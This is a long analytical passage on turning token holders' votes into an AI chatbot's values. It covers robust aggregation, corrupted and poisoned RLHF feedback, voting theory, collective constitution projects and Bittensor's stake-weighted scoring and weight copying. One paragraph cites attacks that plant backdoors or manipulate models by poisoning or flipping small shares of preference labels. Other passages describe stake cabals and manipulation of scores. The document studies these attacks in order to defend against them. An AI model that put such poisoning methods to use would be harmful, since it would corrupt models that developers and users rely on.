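Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) showed in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that Krum can fail without any attackers. If about half the workers submit +1 and the others −1, the true average is close to 0, but Krum outputs +1 or −1. They then trained models to recognise handwritten digits, using 20 honest workers with different data and far more examples of some digits than of others. Averaging reached 98.8% accuracy and Krum 89.9%, and two rules based on medians did worse. According to the paper, the models trained with these rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

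The same paper also describes an attack in which the attackers all copy one honest worker, so no filter can tell them apart from that worker. When 5 of 25 workers did this, Krum's accuracy fell to 37%, while averaging still reached 93%. A hostile group of token holders could do the same by repeating one sincere member's opinion.

Karimireddy and colleagues partly remedy this by putting the contributions into random groups, averaging each group, and applying a rule such as Krum to the averages. Minority contributions then affect the averages instead of standing alone, but so do hostile ones. If the hundred owners formed 50 pairs, 20 hostile owners could contaminate 20 of the 50 averages, which would raise the hostile share of the inputs from 20% to 40%.

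Better rules can reduce this problem but not remove it. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) prove that for any rule, the squared error can reach at least f/(n − 2f) times the variance of the honest contributions, which is their average squared distance from their own mean. With 10 possible attackers among the hundred owners, the factor is 0.125. With 33 it is 0.97, so the result can be about as far from the honest average as a typical honest owner is. The bound is zero only if there are no attackers or the honest owners all agree.

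Krum can do much worse than this minimum. In Bareilles and colleagues' example, the contributors form two camps of nearly equal size, and Krum chooses the larger. With 100 contributors, 33 of them hostile, the honest split can again be 49 to 18. If the hostile contributors side with the 18, Krum outputs that camp's position, and its squared error is 2.7 times the variance. MultiKrum, which averages several low-scoring contributions instead of picking one, has better guarantees when attackers are few. In the seven-owner example, it would average the five lowest-scoring answers, including the answer of 2, and output 6.8.

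*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested such rules on medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions. The rules helped against attacks. On images of skin lesions, one attacker lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points under plain averaging, compared with 2.2 to 5.5 under the robust rules. But with no attackers, most of the rules gave less influence to whichever hospital's contributions were the most unusual. This was the smallest hospital in the heart disease data, a Swiss one with 30 patients, but often the largest in the skin data.

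Malkani also weighted the hospitals by how much data they held, which resembles weighting members by stake. One of the six hospitals had 53.4% of the skin images, and under two of the weighted rules its contribution became the entire result. When that hospital turned hostile, accuracy under one of these rules fell to about 12%, close to random guessing. Malkani suggests counting each hospital once when filtering contributions and applying the weights afterwards, which limited the damage from attacks to 3 points or less.

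Filtering by hospital works because everybody knows how many hospitals there are. A token community that filters by account is open to Sybil attacks, in which one person opens many accounts, and one that filters by stake risks letting its largest holder decide everything. To avoid both problems, the community would have to verify who its members are, which voting by stake was supposed to make unnecessary.

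Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, call a single shared set of parameters "statistically inappropriate" when honest contributors' data differ. In their method, contributors jointly train a common core, and each adds a personal final layer. The owners could likewise build several chatbots on one core, but they would then no longer be choosing one set of values for everybody.

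### Training on corrupted feedback

Members might instead compare pairs of answers, as in RLHF. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, provide an early method for handling false comparisons. They assume that there is a true reward function r, which gives every answer a score. The probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

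σ(r(A) − r(B) + δ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and δ is that comparison's error. For most comparisons δ is zero. The method estimates the rewards and the errors together, with a penalty on errors so that it assumes as few as possible. It improved a version of Llama 2 on dialogue and summarisation, with Claude 3 as the judge.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true reward if the number of corrupted comparisons grows more slowly than the total. This condition is plausible for careless mistakes but less so for a minority opinion. If 30% of the owners want the chatbot to decline, their share of the comparisons stays at about 30% however many the community collects. Bukharin and colleagues list "personal bias" among the causes of incorrect labels. A smaller group of sincere dissenters could meet the condition, and the method might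 then treat their preferences as errors to remove.

Later work deals more directly with deliberate attacks. *SAFER* (2025) reports earlier experiments in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor, and flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate models. The second figure is about a hundredth of the one-third hostile share that a consensus protocol can tolerate, so staying under that limit does not make training safe. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) offers a defence for fixed datasets when the attacker can flip only a limited number of labels.

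*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) bounds the total loss, compared with the best possible behaviour, of a system that keeps learning from new comparisons. Over K rounds, the main parts of the bound are the loss from ordinary learning, which grows with the square root of K, and the loss from corruption, which grows in proportion to C, the number of flipped labels. If C stays fixed, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If hostile members keep flipping 1% of the labels, the bound on that average does not shrink to zero, however long training continues.

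Researchers in this area still tend to treat disagreement as noise. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists task difficulty, a shortage of experts and "systematic differences across annotators" among the reasons preference data is noisy. But a community voting on values wants to measure those differences.

### What the safety premise can claim

Consensus research supports a narrower version of the third premise of the argument for stake, that a result is safe as long as hostile members hold less than a threshold share. If hostile validators hold less than a third of the stake that secures the ledger, its users won't see two conflicting confirmed tallies. In training, robust aggregation rules can limit how far a given number of attackers pull the model from the honest members' average, but the limit loosens as honest members disagree more.

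Oh and colleagues need a stronger guarantee, because they want the process to protect a community's values. Their premise depends on who counts as hostile. If hostile members are those who break the protocol, the threshold gives no protection against people who follow it while taking bribes or pursuing terrible aims. If they are those with bad values, somebody has to decide which values are bad, the question the vote was meant to settle, before anyone can measure the hostile share.

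## Turning many members' values into one model's training

Even a community with no hostile members needs a way to turn its members' different values into one training signal. Members can vote on written principles, compare answers, or provide sample answers for the model to imitate.

Developers usually train a model on written principles through Constitutional AI. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses, and then train the first model to write responses that score well. Members never see the picks, but they can read the principles and argue about them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as more transparent than the "opaque choices" of hired raters. It is less clear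 how closely models follow their principles. *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which a few general principles made a model fairly harmless, while specific ones gave finer control. It adds that nobody had yet studied how closely a model follows individual principles.

Members can express their values by comparing answers instead of writing principles. For example, each member sees two answers about assisted dying and picks one, and the reward model learns to predict these choices. The drawback is that nobody can tell what the community decided by reading ten thousand choices.

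The most direct way to train members' values into a model is to have members write sample answers for it to imitate. If 70 of 100 samples give both sides of a debate, the model will tend to give both sides too. A member's influence then depends on how many samples they write, unless someone adjusts how much each sample counts.

All three routes involve a voting rule, even if nobody chose one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) says the loss functions that guide training "act as implicit aggregation rules".

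### Averages and medians

Suppose five members must decide how strict the chatbot should be about medical questions, on a scale from 0 (answer everything) to 10 (refuse everything).

| Member | Tokens | Preferred setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | 40 | 9 |
| Emil | 25 | 2 |
| Farah | 20 | 3 |
| Goran | 10 | 2 |
| Hana | 5 | 1 |

The stake-weighted mean multiplies each setting by its supporter's share of the tokens and adds up the results:

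0.40 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.95.

The stake-weighted median is the setting of the middle token when all the tokens are ordered from the lowest setting to the highest. Hana's, Emil's and Goran's tokens make up the first 40, and Farah's 20 take the total past 50, so the median is Farah's setting, 3. If each person counts once, the settings in order are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9, and the median is 2.

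Taking the mean gives members a reason to exaggerate. If Dora says 10 instead of 9, the mean rises to 5.35, which is closer to what she wants. The others can retaliate by all saying 0, which lowers the mean to 4. At that point no member can gain by changing their answer, even though none of the answers are real opinions.

Neither median moves when Dora exaggerates, because her preference was already above both. She could shift the stake-weighted median only by claiming to want a setting below 3, which would move it further from her real preference. A rule is strategyproof if no member can gain by misreporting. Both medians are strategyproof if each member likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite.

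The stake-weighted median gives no protection against a member who holds more than half the stake. If Dora buys 11 of Emil's tokens, she has 51, and the median jumps from 3 to 9 because her answer now always sets it. The mean would rise only to 5.72 if everyone answered honestly, because it still counts the minority's answers. The median resists the lying that the mean invites, but it leaves the minority with no influence once one member holds a majority. Among the hundred owners, Ana and Ben could also set the median together, because they jointly hold a majority of the staked votes.

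The one-person-one-vote median stays at 2 no matter how many tokens Dora buys. But if nobody checks identities, she needs only four extra accounts to move it to 9.

### Questions with more than one dimension

Most questions about a chatbot's values don't fit on a single scale. Members might have to choose whether a chatbot asked about assisted dying should give both sides of the debate, decline to answer, or lecture the user. Two members can agree on which option is best and still disagree on which is worst.

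In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a strategyproof voting rule must be a dictatorship, in which one particular member's favourite always wins, if members can rank the options in any order, at least three options can win, and the rule doesn't use chance. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to the median, which assumes that preferences follow a scale, or to a majority vote between two options.

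Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard RLHF ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each of the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up.

Suppose 60 owners would most like the chatbot to give both sides, then to decline, then to lecture, while 40 would most like it to decline, then to give both sides, then to lecture. Giving both sides beats declining in 60% of comparisons and lecturing in all of them, an average of 80%. Declining averages 70%, so giving both sides wins. If the 40 pretend to prefer lecturing to giving both sides, the average for giving both sides falls to 60% and declining stays at 70%. The chatbot then learns to decline, as the 40 wanted.

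The Borda count can also fail when everyone is honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. The majority gains a little convenience, while some poorer students never learn how they could afford college. Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

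The paper doesn't discuss tokens, but its proof allows any mix of raters. If training sampled members' comparisons in proportion to their stake, the result would presumably be a stake-weighted Borda count. Stake might make up for the missing information if people bought more tokens when they cared more about the answers. But people also hold more tokens because they are richer, which would give the poorer students in the Pell Grant example even less influence.

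The same theorem may apply to written principles. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat a dataset that combines several criteria like one that combines several people's preferences. If a constitution contains conflicting principles, and training applies them one at a time to fit a single reward model, something like a Borda count would also determine the balance between them. The members would have voted on each principle but not on that balance.

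Siththaranjan and colleagues' partial remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They trained it on a mixture of ratings for helpfulness and for harmlessness, without labels showing which were which. The answers explained only 53% of the variation in scores, compared with at least 77% when the ratings used one criterion, so the method had detected the hidden conflict. A community could use this method to find the questions that divide its members, but the members would still have to decide them.

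### Duplicate answers

Somebody also has to choose which answers members compare, and near-duplicates can change the winner. Suppose 70 owners rank presenting both sides first, declining second and lecturing last, while the other 30 prefer declining, then lecturing, then presenting both sides. Across its pairwise comparisons, presenting both sides averages 70% of the vote and declining averages 65%. If a reworded copy of the lecture is added, presenting both sides still averages 70%, but declining, which everyone prefers to either lecture, rises to 77% and wins, even though no owner has changed their mind or lied.

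Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard RLHF has this weakness. They propose giving less weight to an answer the more closely it resembles others in the dataset, so that an answer and its near-copy together count about as much as one of them would alone. In a small test, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of rater who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method, but barely changed the weighted method's scores. The researchers designed the test to show the problem and make no claim about how common it is in practice.

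This matters for a community that lets anyone submit answers, because weighting votes by stake stops a Sybil attacker from gaining votes through extra identities but doesn't limit how many answers anyone can submit.

### What one dishonest labeller can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how labellers, the people who compare answers, can lie to steer the final model. Suppose one labeller cares only about how thorough an answer is, and another only about how gentle it is. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 for thoroughness and 0 for gentleness. Training that maximises the labellers' total satisfaction favours A, by 1 to 0.75. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike gentleness as much as they like thoroughness, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first labeller gains 0.25 by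 lying, and the other loses 0.5.

The damage can be much worse. In another of their examples, all but one of the labellers want the same answer. The remaining labeller claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and the method then chooses an answer that is almost worthless to everyone. This works because the others' real preferences are mild, and the method lets one labeller report a preference as strong as all of theirs combined. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat labellers equally, but unequal weights would seem to make the attack easier, since a member with 40% of the stake would need to exaggerate far less than a member with 1%.

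Making the method strategyproof can lower the labellers' total satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method can do as badly as 1/k of the best achievable total. That is 20% for five labellers and 1% for a hundred. This can happen when each labeller has a different favourite answer and one further answer is everybody's close second choice. Choosing that answer would satisfy nearly everyone, but if one labeller dictates the result, they pick their own favourite, which satisfies only them. This is a worst case, and a dictator with typical tastes would do far less harm.

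Weighting members by stake in the same argument suggests that the ceiling becomes the largest holder's share, which would raise it from 20% to 40% in the five-member example. That is hardly an improvement, because the rule that reaches 40% lets Dora decide everything, and her satisfaction then counts as 40% of the total.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by adding assumptions. Their method, the pessimistic median, has three steps:

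1. Estimate from each labeller's comparisons how much they value each feature of an answer, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median across labellers.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best if the true values are the least favourable ones within those margins.

The method is approximately strategyproof. The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. Quadrupling n halves this limit. The result also approaches the best achievable total as both labellers and comparisons increase.

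These guarantees require that each labeller's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, that the comparisons cover the possible behaviours well, and that the model can adjust each feature independently. The last assumption in effect splits a complicated question into separate scales, where medians work. That assumption is doubtful for a chatbot. A more thorough answer about assisted dying, for example, will usually be longer and may be more distressing, so the owners can't set thoroughness, length and gentleness separately.

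Weighting the median by stake would probably preserve the incentive to be honest, for the same reason as in the five-member example. But anyone with more than half the stake would set every feature. The result would also approach the best total more slowly, because that depends on averaging over many people, and when one member holds 40% of the stake, the average is effectively over fewer people.

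Other researchers propose paying labellers in a way that makes honesty profitable. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. A token community would at least have a currency for paying labellers.

### Answers that may not be preferences

All these methods assume that people have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people answer questions they have no opinion on, and give a different answer when asked again.

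Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two datasets of ratings. In one, a person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In the other, where people rated how harmful requests were, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between two wordings of the same request. Less consistent raters also tended to rate requests as less harmful. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

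The wording test used only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues haven't shown that removing inconsistent raters produces a better model. They also accept that many ratings are sound, especially when one answer is clearly better. But the unstable ratings were often about contested subjects, which is a problem for a vote on values. Nothing suggests that members with more tokens have more settled opinions. If Dora chose 9 because of the question's wording, stake weighting still gives her rating 40% of the vote. Filtering out inconsistent members might help, but whoever designed the filter could reverse a close decision.

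### Projects that count people

Several projects have tried to put public values into a model by counting people rather than tokens. The most complete is Collective Constitutional AI (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, and left out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

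Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before adding any. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

To choose among these, Huang and colleagues sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. A statement's score, called group-aware consensus, is the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. Both groups count equally whatever their size, so the larger can't outvote the smaller. But a minority too small to form its own group doesn't get this protection, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence*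 describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The score would also be risky in a community open to anyone, because an attacker with enough accounts could presumably form a group and veto any statement.

The researchers kept considerable discretion. They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They merged similar statements and reworded every statement as an instruction. They left out "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution can't give a model the means to do so. They left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

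Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared roughly half their ideas. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well at maths and language, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. These differences fit the constitutions, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles.

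OpenAI gave ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to test ways of involving the public (*Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024). The Inclusive.AI team let people spread voting tokens across statements. Many teams saw opinions shift, even from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. One team produced guidelines for chatbots, including on vaccine information, that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But in every session a few people strongly objected to any restriction on what an AI assistant may answer, and majority voting overruled them.

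OpenAI then set up a team to build public input into its models. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants. The participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some of it where they didn't. OpenAI decided which changes to make, so this was a consultation.

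CIP has since let small communities write their own constitutions. Its *Community Models* describes work with Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers, and people returning to society after long prison sentences. The communities used Polis and group-aware consensus. Each time the model answers, it drafts a response, checks the draft against the constitution's principles and revises it, without being retrained. This is cheaper than training and takes effect at once, but it works only while the operator keeps those steps in place.

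| Project | Participants | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Votes on statements, then training | Less social bias, equal ability |
| Democratic Inputs | Ten teams, each with its own participants | Varied, including deliberation and several kinds of vote | Prototypes, then a team at OpenAI |
| Community Models | Three small communities | Votes on statements, applied as the model answers | Working chatbots that people seldom used |

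In their constitution, the former prisoners instructed the model to recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer, because standard advice can be risky for people on parole. CIP doubts that outside experts would have thought of this. All three communities finished their constitutions, but few members used the chatbots much afterward. Many found it easier to ask an ordinary chatbot for what they wanted.

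Collective Constitutional AI relied on a survey company to find real people, and Community Models worked with existing communities. A token community open to strangers has neither safeguard. These projects show that ordinary people can write principles that developers can use, but not whether an anonymous community could do the same.

### One compromise or several variants

A single model can end up with values that nobody wants. In the five-member example, the mean is 4.95, but no member chose a setting between Farah's 3 and Dora's 9. Members would be an average of 3.2 points from their preferred settings, compared with 2 points for the stake-weighted median. Two variants, one set at 2 and the other at 9, would reduce that distance to 0.4.

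The separate variants that Allen and colleagues envisage for different communities could share the same blockchain infrastructure. The variants would suit people who think no single set of values is right for everyone. They would also make lying less useful, since members who dislike a result could leave instead of manipulating the vote. Ghafouri and colleagues caution that variants make sense when people hold different values, but not when they have merely understood the question differently.

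Variants work best when they affect only the people who choose them. Dora's strict chatbot does little harm to Hana, who can use another. But if a community votes for a chatbot that helps with fraud, the victims have no vote and can't avoid the harm by choosing a different chatbot.

Some decisions also require one system for everybody. CIP concluded from its trials that collective governance is most useful for AI systems that individuals can't adjust for themselves, such as a hospital's triage system or a school district's AI tutor. A hospital can't let each patient choose the variant that puts them first in the queue. Variants are therefore easier to offer for personal chatbots than for institutional systems, where people have more need of a vote.

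Allen and colleagues point out that separate variants also require a way to decide who belongs to each community. A religious group could vote on how its own chatbot discusses assisted dying, but if anyone could buy its tokens, the group's opponents could vote too.

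## Stake-weighted scoring of AI models in Bittensor

Bittensor is the largest running system in which stake-weighted judgments decide which AI work gets paid. Its participants score work such as answers to prompts or generated images. They don't vote on a model's values or on changes to the network's software. The Opentensor Foundation controls those changes through three keys, according to Bittensor's *Governance*. Bittensor still offers the best evidence on how stake weighting behaves when a lot of money depends on it. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) puts the payments at about $1.2 million a day.

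### Subnets, miners, validators and delegators

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of AI work, such as language modelling, image generation or protein folding. Maymin counted 128 of them in March 2026. A subnet's creator writes the rules for what work to do and how to score it. Miners do the work, and validators test and score the miners. The one-third limit applies to the validators who keep a blockchain's ledger, not to these. Bittensor pays in newly created tokens, of which the subnet's owner receives 18%, the miners 41%, and the validators and their delegators the other 41%.

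Delegators assign their stake to a validator and share the validator's earnings after the validator takes a commission. For example, if a validator earns 100 tokens and takes 18%, a delegator who supplied a tenth of the stake receives 8.2 tokens.

*Incentivizing Intelligence*, by Hu, Dawn and Shaabana, proposed a more ambitious founding design, in which AI systems would rank one another by training neural networks to learn their neighbours' value. High-ranking systems would gain weight in later rankings, whereas in the current system weight comes from stake.

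Scoring is necessary because nobody can prove that one answer is better than another. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* contrasts this with storage networks such as Filecoin, where a cryptographic proof shows whether somebody has stored a file. The quality of the staked submissions described by Oh and colleagues can't be proved either. Bittensor therefore compares each validator's scores with those of the other validators.

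### How Yuma Consensus turns scores into pay

Yuma Consensus is the algorithm that does this. It runs in each subnet roughly every 72 minutes. Bittensor's specification and the step-by-step guide, Learn Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, give the same formulas, which are easier to follow with slightly simpler symbols:

1. Each validator i gives each miner j a score, Wᵢⱼ. A validator's scores add up to 1, so a high score for one miner leaves less for the rest.
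2. The algorithm sets a benchmark for each miner, Cⱼ. This is the largest score w for which Σᵢ Sᵢ[Wᵢⱼ ≥ w] ≥ κ. Here Sᵢ is the validator's share of the stake, and the bracket equals 1 if the validator gave at least w and 0 otherwise. With κ at its usual 0.5, the benchmark is the highest score that at least half the stake supports.
3. It cuts every score above the benchmark down to the benchmark and leaves lower scores alone. The clipped score is min(Wᵢⱼ, Cⱼ).
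4. It adds up the clipped scores, weighted by stake, to get the miner's total, Rⱼ = Σᵢ Sᵢ min(Wᵢⱼ, Cⱼ). The miner's share of the miners' pay is Mⱼ = Rⱼ / Σₖ Rₖ.
5. It gives each validator a bond with each miner, which works like a shareholding in that miner's success. The new bond is SᵢUᵢⱼ / Σₖ SₖUₖⱼ, where Uᵢⱼ = (1 − β)Wᵢⱼ + β min(Wᵢⱼ, Cⱼ). The penalty β is 1 by default, so only the clipped score counts.
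6. It blends the new bond with the old one, typically in the proportion 10% to 90%, to get Bᵢⱼ. The validator's share of the validators' pay is Σⱼ BᵢⱼMⱼ.

Suppose a subnet has three validators, Ivo, Jana and Kofi, with stakes of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. They give miner A scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Only Kofi's 0.25 supports a score as high as 0.9. Jana and Kofi both gave at least 0.3, and together they hold 0.60, so the benchmark is 0.3. The algorithm cuts Kofi's score to 0.3, and A's total is

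0.40 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.26.

Without clipping it would be 0.41.

If B is the only other miner, its scores must be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. B's benchmark is then 0.7 and its total is 0.55, so miner A receives 32% of the miners' pay, compared with 41% without clipping.

With the full penalty, and once the bonds have settled, a validator's pay is proportional to its stake multiplied by the fraction of its scores that remains after clipping.

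| Validator | Stake | Score for A | Score for B | Fraction surviving | Share of validators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 44% |
| Jana | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 43% |
| Kofi | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 12% |

Kofi has a quarter of the stake but earns an eighth of the pay. If he owns miner A and was trying to enrich it, the algorithm worked as intended.

### When one side holds most of the stake

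Now suppose Kofi holds 0.55 of the stake, Ivo 0.25 and Jana 0.20, and nobody changes their scores. The benchmark is in effect a stake-weighted median, so a majority holder always sets it, and A's is now Kofi's 0.9. Nothing of his is clipped, and A's total is

0.55 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.605.

Miner B's benchmark falls to 0.1, the score Kofi gave it. Miner A now receives 86% of the miners' pay and Kofi receives 78% of the validators' pay, while Ivo and Jana are penalised for overrating B.

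Bittensor's guarantee explicitly assumes that honest participants hold most of the stake. But rewards are paid in tokens that add to the recipient's stake, so a dishonest minority that keeps earning a larger share of the rewards than its share of the stake will eventually hold a majority. In Bittensor's simulations of 512-participant networks, honest validators held 60% of the stake, and a single cabal that inflated its own miners' scores held the rest. To keep their 60%, the honest side had to do 60% of the useful work if honest validators gave similar work identical scores. The requirement rose to 67% if those scores typically varied by a fifth of their average, and to 73% if they varied by two fifths.

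Real subnets usually fall between those last two cases. This allows what Bittensor calls a "40% stake + 30% utility attack", in which a group with 40% of the stake that does 30% of the useful work can gain a majority over time. The protection weakens as honest validators disagree more, and the robust training rules that Bareilles and colleagues studied have the same weakness. People scoring answers about assisted dying would probably disagree far more than people scoring weather forecasts.

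Changing the threshold κ doesn't help much. A κ of 0.4 lets smaller cabals manipulate pay, while a κ of 0.6 gives no protection unless at least 60% of the stake is honest.

### The cost of rewarding agreement

Kofi might have been right about miner A, for example if A had just released a much better model that Ivo and Jana hadn't tested properly. The algorithm can't distinguish this from favouritism, so Kofi loses the same amount either way. Bond smoothing offers some compensation, because a validator who backs a good miner early builds up a bond before others do. But he earns less until the others agree with him, and if they never do, he gets no reward for being right.

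Validators' scores are public, so Kofi could instead skip testing and submit Jana's 0.3 and 0.7, which would raise his share of the pay from 12% to 26%. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, proves under simplifying assumptions that a validator earns the most in a single round by reporting the consensus score for every miner. According to Learn Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large copiers used to submit the stake-weighted median of everyone's scores. They earned more per token than any honest validator, because honest validators disagree slightly with one another.

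New validators have a further reason to copy other validators' weights. Taostats' *Weight Copying* explains that miners on some subnets ignore requests from validators with little stake, so those validators can't test the miners' work. By copying, a new validator can show good returns and attract delegators.

If enough validators copy each other's scores, bad miners last longer, good new miners take longer to be recognized, and a few honest validators do all the evaluation. A subnet would then have fewer independent judgments than validators. Because validators may be copying, close agreement among them in Bittensor is weak evidence that their scores are accurate.

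Rewarding agreement with the majority would be a serious flaw in a vote on values. Suppose the hundred owners of the chatbot used Yuma Consensus to score sample answers about assisted dying. An owner who preferred an unpopular answer would earn less for saying so, and an owner with no opinion would earn the most by repeating the majority's. Owners would therefore have a financial incentive to hide the disagreement the community wanted to measure.

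### Hiding the scores

Bittensor's main countermeasure is to keep scores secret until they are out of date. Learn Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains that the blockchain stores each validator's scores in encrypted form, and nobody, including the validator who submitted them, can read them until a set time has passed. The decryption key comes from Drand, a separate network that publishes random numbers on a schedule. In earlier versions, validators revealed their own scores, so they could wait to see others' scores and withhold any of their own that would hurt them. They can no longer do this because decryption is automatic.

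*Weight Copying in Bittensor* tested the idea by simulation, using real scores and stakes from 30 subnets. The simulation included an imaginary validator with 5% of the stake that always copied the latest visible consensus, and it delayed the scores by up to about a day. On 20 subnets, some delay made the copier earn less per token than the median validator. The shortest delay that did so ranged from 1.2 to 22.8 hours. No delay tested was enough on the other 10 subnets.

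A copier who earns less than the median validator may still keep copying, because the alternative is to delegate to another validator and pay a commission, which was 18% by default at the time. Copying therefore remains worthwhile unless it earns at least 18% less than honest work, and its earnings did not fall that far on any of the 30 subnets. *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor* (Liu, Yu and Steeves, 2024) reports from the same data that secrecy reduced the copier's relative earnings by 0% to 11%. The data cover only about two days, and all of these researchers worked for Opentensor.

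Keeping recent scores secret does not prevent copying when the right scores hardly change, because old scores are then as good as new ones. Learn Bittensor advises subnet owners to keep demanding improvement from miners so that the rankings move. That is sensible for a contest between image generators, but a community's views on assisted dying might not change from one year to the next, and it would be perverse to unsettle them to catch copiers.

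Delays also hurt new miners. After a grace period, a subnet removes miners who perform badly, and if the scores stay hidden for longer than the grace period, a miner can lose its place before its work has counted. Subnet owners decide whether to use the feature, and in August 2026 it was still off by default.

Liu and colleagues also proposed "liquid alpha", which makes bonds grow faster with poorly rated miners than with highly rated ones. A validator who spots an undervalued miner early therefore gains more, and one who copies others later gains less. The *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* describes a later version of the algorithm that gives each pair of validator and miner its own rate of bond growth.

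There is little evidence on how well these measures work in practice. In TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*, a staking company says that copiers and other validators now earn nearly the same returns, thanks partly to its own software. The company has an interest in saying so. Even if it is right, copying is still more profitable, because copiers don't pay for testing.

Opentensor's working paper also suggests methods for tasks with no right answer to check against, such as summarising a text. One is peer prediction, in which two validators score several miners, some of them in common. The scheme rewards them for giving matching scores to the same miner and subtracts a payment for matching scores on different miners. A validator who gives every miner the same score gains nothing, since the two payments cancel out. Another method, which the paper leaves for future work,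 is to slip in occasional tests with known answers and impose penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable. The paper also concedes that copying is hard even to define, since an honest validator with a slow connection can look like a copier.

### Who held the stake

The distribution of stake limits how safe Yuma Consensus can be. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured that distribution using 6.66 million daily records from 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025. They work at FLock.io, another decentralised-AI company, so they have some interest in finding fault with Bittensor, but their data come from public blockchain records.

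In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. They held less than half in only three subnets. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together control a majority of the stake, which would let them set every benchmark, as Kofi did.

These figures include miners, who hold most of the wallets and don't need much stake to do their work. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held a median of 66% of the stake, which is a fairer measure of who controls the scores but still very concentrated. Some subnets had more than 10,000 wallets over the period, but a subnet now has room for only 256 participants at a time, so the totals probably include many who had left. When Lui and Sun took snapshots over time, the typical share of wallets needed for a majority was still only 1 to 2%, or three to five wallets in a full subnet of 256.

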